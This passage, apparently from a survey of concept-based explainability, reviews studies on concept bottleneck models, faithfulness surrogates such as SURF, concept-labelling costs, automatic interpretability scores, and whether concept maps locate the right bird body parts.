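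Editing concepts might still reduce misplaced trust in the model. When doctors left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images. When they edited concepts, they agreed with its original label 65.6% of the time, but they may have made the edits because they already disagreed with that label. In a second study, of 104 people playing blackjack, editing increased agreement with the model but did not significantly improve accuracy.

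*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares sources of corrections on an artificial task about robots. In one setting, a bottleneck model started at 84.5% accuracy. When at most one uncertain concept per robot was corrected, accuracy rose to 91.8% with perfect corrections and 88.6% with an expert's, but fell to 83.9% with a language model's. The expert's corrections helped less when they covered every uncertain concept, raising accuracy only to 86.0%.

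### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

A readable explanation is faithful only if it accounts for the model's output. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) tests this by trying to rebuild the output from the explanation alone. The rule that turns concept values back into class scores is called a surrogate. It represents the reasoning a reader would have to do, so if the surrogate is complicated, an explanation can get a good faithfulness score even though no reader could use it.

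Two earlier methods for discovering concepts, ICE and ConceptSHAP, each came with a surrogate. ICE's surrogate rebuilds the activations from the concept values, then runs the model's own final layer. ConceptSHAP's trains a network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activations. Neither surrogate uses the importance scores that the reader sees.

Their own surrogate, SURF, multiplies each concept value by its importance and adds up the results:

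$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, c_{ik}$$

Here $c_{ik}$ is the value of concept $k$ in the explanation for class $i$, $\alpha_{ik}$ is its importance, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the rebuilt class score. One SURF metric is the average absolute error in these scores. The other converts the true and rebuilt scores into probabilities, $p$ and $\hat{p}$, and computes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

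for each image, then averages over images. If the model gives zebra 0.7, horse 0.2 and cow 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the error is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

To test the surrogates, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations of a ResNet-50 that recognises about a hundred kinds of object. The first, perfect explanation uses the final layer's weights, with their directions as concepts and their lengths as importances. The second has random importances, and the third has both random importances and random concepts. A sound measure should give the perfect explanation the lowest error and the fully random one the highest. The table shows the probability errors.

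| Surrogate | Perfect | Random importances | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's surrogate made random concepts look far more faithful than perfect ones. It matched the model's class on 97.6% of images with random concepts, but on only 9.0% with the perfect explanation. When the researchers trained it with a different loss, agreement was about 6% in all three cases, so the score depends heavily on training. ICE's surrogate detects random concepts but not random importances.

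Only SURF passes the check, but its perfect score is guaranteed because its formula is the same as the final layer's, apart from a constant. It also hardly separates the two random explanations.

The researchers then used SURF to test seven methods that discover concepts without labels, with five concepts per class. The last row of the table repeats the fully random explanation for comparison.

| Method | Same top class as the model | Probability error |
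|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| All random | 1.3% | 0.883 |

HU-MCD matched the model's top class most often, but it did worse than the sparse autoencoder when the measure covered every class. CRAFT usually gave the right top class, yet its probability error was almost the same as for random concepts. The HU-MCD paper reported that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD, using a test that deletes concepts from the image. When measured with SURF, HU-MCD was more faithful only for short lists of concepts, and MCD overtook it as the lists grew.

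Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful, but some of the error may come from the scale of the importances. Suppose the class scores are 4, 2 and 0. If an explanation's importances are all ten times too small, the rebuilt scores are 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The classes are still ranked correctly, but the probability of the top class falls from 0.87 to 0.40, so the error is about 0.47. Scale probably also explains how random importances could give the right top class for 97.5% of images and still have an error of 0.862.

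SURF also tests more than some of these methods try to explain. Most of them look for zebra concepts, for example, only in pictures of zebras, whereas SURF applies those concepts to every picture. But ICE, MCD and HU-MCD may score too well, because they add to the concepts a remainder that a person can't interpret.

Only MCD and HU-MCD became steadily more faithful with more concepts, and both soon levelled off. SURF needs about 200 operations per image, compared with 614,000 for ICE's surrogate and 205 million for ConceptSHAP's, so a tester could recompute it at every step of a robustness search. However, SURF works only for the final layer.

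### Labels and control over meaning

Developers have the most control over what a concept means when experts label the training images, but expert labeling is slow. For the related task of marking biomedical concepts in research abstracts, *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) reports that an expert took nearly six months to annotate 300 abstracts. A pipeline of language models annotated more than 90,000 for under $150. That price seems to exclude hardware, since one stage takes 22.8 seconds per abstract on an A100 GPU, or about 24 days in total.

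A language model can also write the list of concepts. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), one proposed an average of 26.4 concepts for each of the 100 classes in a dataset of small photographs. Filters removed long names, near-synonyms and concepts too similar to a class name. This left an average of 17.5 concepts per class, or up to 1,750 in total, which is more than anyone is likely to read.

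*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) compares concept labels from people with labels from vision-language models such as CLIP. The table shows some of the results for computer-drawn shapes and for the birds in CUB as F1 scores, which count mistakes on both present and absent concepts. A perfect score is 1.

| Source of concept labels | Shapes, concepts | Shapes, final label | Birds, concepts | Birds, species |
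|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, all training images | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| People, 340 images | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| CLIP (LF-CBM) | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Object detector (VLG-CBM) | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| People, 340 images, with CLIP (VH-CBM) | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

With CLIP's labels, the model for shapes almost always predicted the final label correctly, but its concept predictions were not much better than those of a model that always predicts "absent", which would score about 0.46. A developer who checked only the final labels would not notice the poor concept predictions.

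Debole and colleagues propose the combination in the last row. Their method uses CLIP's numerical description of each image and estimates a concept from the labelled images with the most similar descriptions. It also estimates its own uncertainty, so an expert can label the least certain concepts first. For birds, labelling 112 concepts in each of 340 images takes at most 38,080 labels, compared with 537,600 for all 4,800 training images. At an assumed five seconds per label, that is 53 hours instead of 747.

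The combination predicted species better than the model trained on every label. Its advantage probably comes from CLIP's image descriptions, since the other model had more human labels. It still depends on CLIP describing the subject well. On photographs of skin lesions, which CLIP describes poorly, the combination's concept score was only 0.67, about the same as with full human labelling.

Discovered concepts, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder, can be found without labels, but nobody chooses what they mean. Debole and colleagues left such methods out because there are no correct labels to score them against. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) names the concepts afterwards and has a model check about 1,000 images for each concept, which takes about 40 queries at 25 images per query. These labels can be wrong, and *Uncertainty-aware Language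 Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for training on language models' labels without accounting for how uncertain those labels are.

### Automatic scores instead of human raters

Checking whether people can understand thousands of discovered concepts also takes a lot of time or money. In their 2024 framework for language models, Li and colleagues had three people rate 200 concepts, with up to five minutes for each. At that pace, one person would need up to 2,048 hours to rate an autoencoder with 24,576 latents. The usual automatic alternative is to have a language model describe a concept and predict from the description where it will be active, then compare the prediction with the real activations. This cost about $1 per concept, which would come to about $24,600 for the same autoencoder.

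Their substitute needs no calls to a language model. It collects the tokens that activate a concept most, along with the context words that influence them, and measures the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. "North", "west" and "southern" would score high, and "task", "musician" and "radiation" would score low. A second version scores the tokens that become most likely when the concept is strongly active. The framework measures faithfulness by removing a concept from the activations, or increasing it slightly, and recording how the model's output changes.

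Li and colleagues then used methods from psychology to test the measures themselves. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, so they computed each one twice on the same concepts and compared its results across ten batches of text. They required a score of at least 0.9 on both tests. Four of the 14 measures failed. The language model's score varied too much between runs. Two readability measures based on how often words occur together and one faithfulness measure varied too much between batches.

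A measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. For readability, this means ranking the concepts as the human raters did. Kendall's correlation measures how closely the two rankings match, and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table also shows how well the raters agreed with each other.

| Compared with human ratings | Tokens that activate the concept | Tokens the concept makes likely |
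|---|---|---|
| Best embedding measure | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Language model's score | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Another human rater | 0.77 | 0.75 |

For the tokens that activate a concept, the embedding measure is about as good as the language model's score, so it mainly saves money. It can also use more than 2,000 text samples, compared with fewer than 100 for the language model. Neither does as well as a second human rater, and Li and colleagues still recommend human evaluation for rigorous work.

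There are no known correct answers to test faithfulness measures against, so researchers checked whether these measures agreed with each other more than with readability measures. On average, they correlated at about 0.5 with each other and 0 to 0.3 with readability measures. But one faithfulness measure that removes the concept correlated more strongly with a readability measure (0.30) than with the measures that slightly increase the concept (0.17), so the faithfulness measures may not all capture the same property.

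Reliability also depended on the layer. The main tests used the third layer of Pythia-70M. In the first layer, all four measures that remove a concept scored below 0.9 for consistency between batches, and one scored only 0.51. Kumar and Ahuja's objection to such measures is more basic: removal may be incomplete or may produce activations that no real input would. The erasure tests on image classifiers had the same problem.

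### Whether the concept is in the picture

Bird photographs allow a more direct check, because people have recorded which concepts each species has and where its body parts appear. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, used these records to test a post-hoc bottleneck, which adds concept vectors to a trained network. They multiplied each concept's value by its weight to get its contribution to the predicted species, then ranked the concepts by contribution.

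According to the labels, the top concept was present in only 49.3% of the test photographs, and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. A concept chosen at random would be present about 20% of the time, because that is the share of labels that are positive. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top concept was "white throat".

Some of these apparent errors may be correct reasoning. If "white throat" has a value of −2 and a weight of −1.5, it adds 3 to the score, because the lack of a white throat is evidence for a redstart. The metric would count this as a mistake. The explanation would still mislead a reader who saw only "white throat" at the top of the list.

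In the second test, which concerns location, Aysel and colleagues drew a heat map for each concept and checked whether its most active region contained the centre of the relevant body part. The table gives the results for the top concept and the share expected from a randomly placed point.

| Share of the image counted as active | Correct location | Random point |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
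| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

The concept maps did only slightly better than random points. Even a map that always highlighted the whole bird would probably beat chance, since most of the image is background. In one photograph of a nuthatch, the map for "grey leg" covered the bird's entire body.

Aysel and colleagues attribute these failures partly to concepts that usually occur together. Animals with hooves, for example, tend to have four legs and eat grass. A detector trained on pictures of these animals can learn the legs or the grass instead of the hooves, and it will detect "hooves" on a cow whose feet are hidden. Raman and colleagues' bird model had a similar problem with hidden tails, even though it was trained with concept labels.

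A bottleneck trained on labels for each individual photograph should do better, as Aysel and colleagues expect, but they did not test one. CUB's concept labels are not fully specific to each photograph. Bogani and colleagues point out that they describe the species, so a bird photographed from behind can still have the label "striped breast". For their study, they chose 20 photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand. Checking all 112 concepts for all 11,788 photographs would mean checking about 1.3 million labels.
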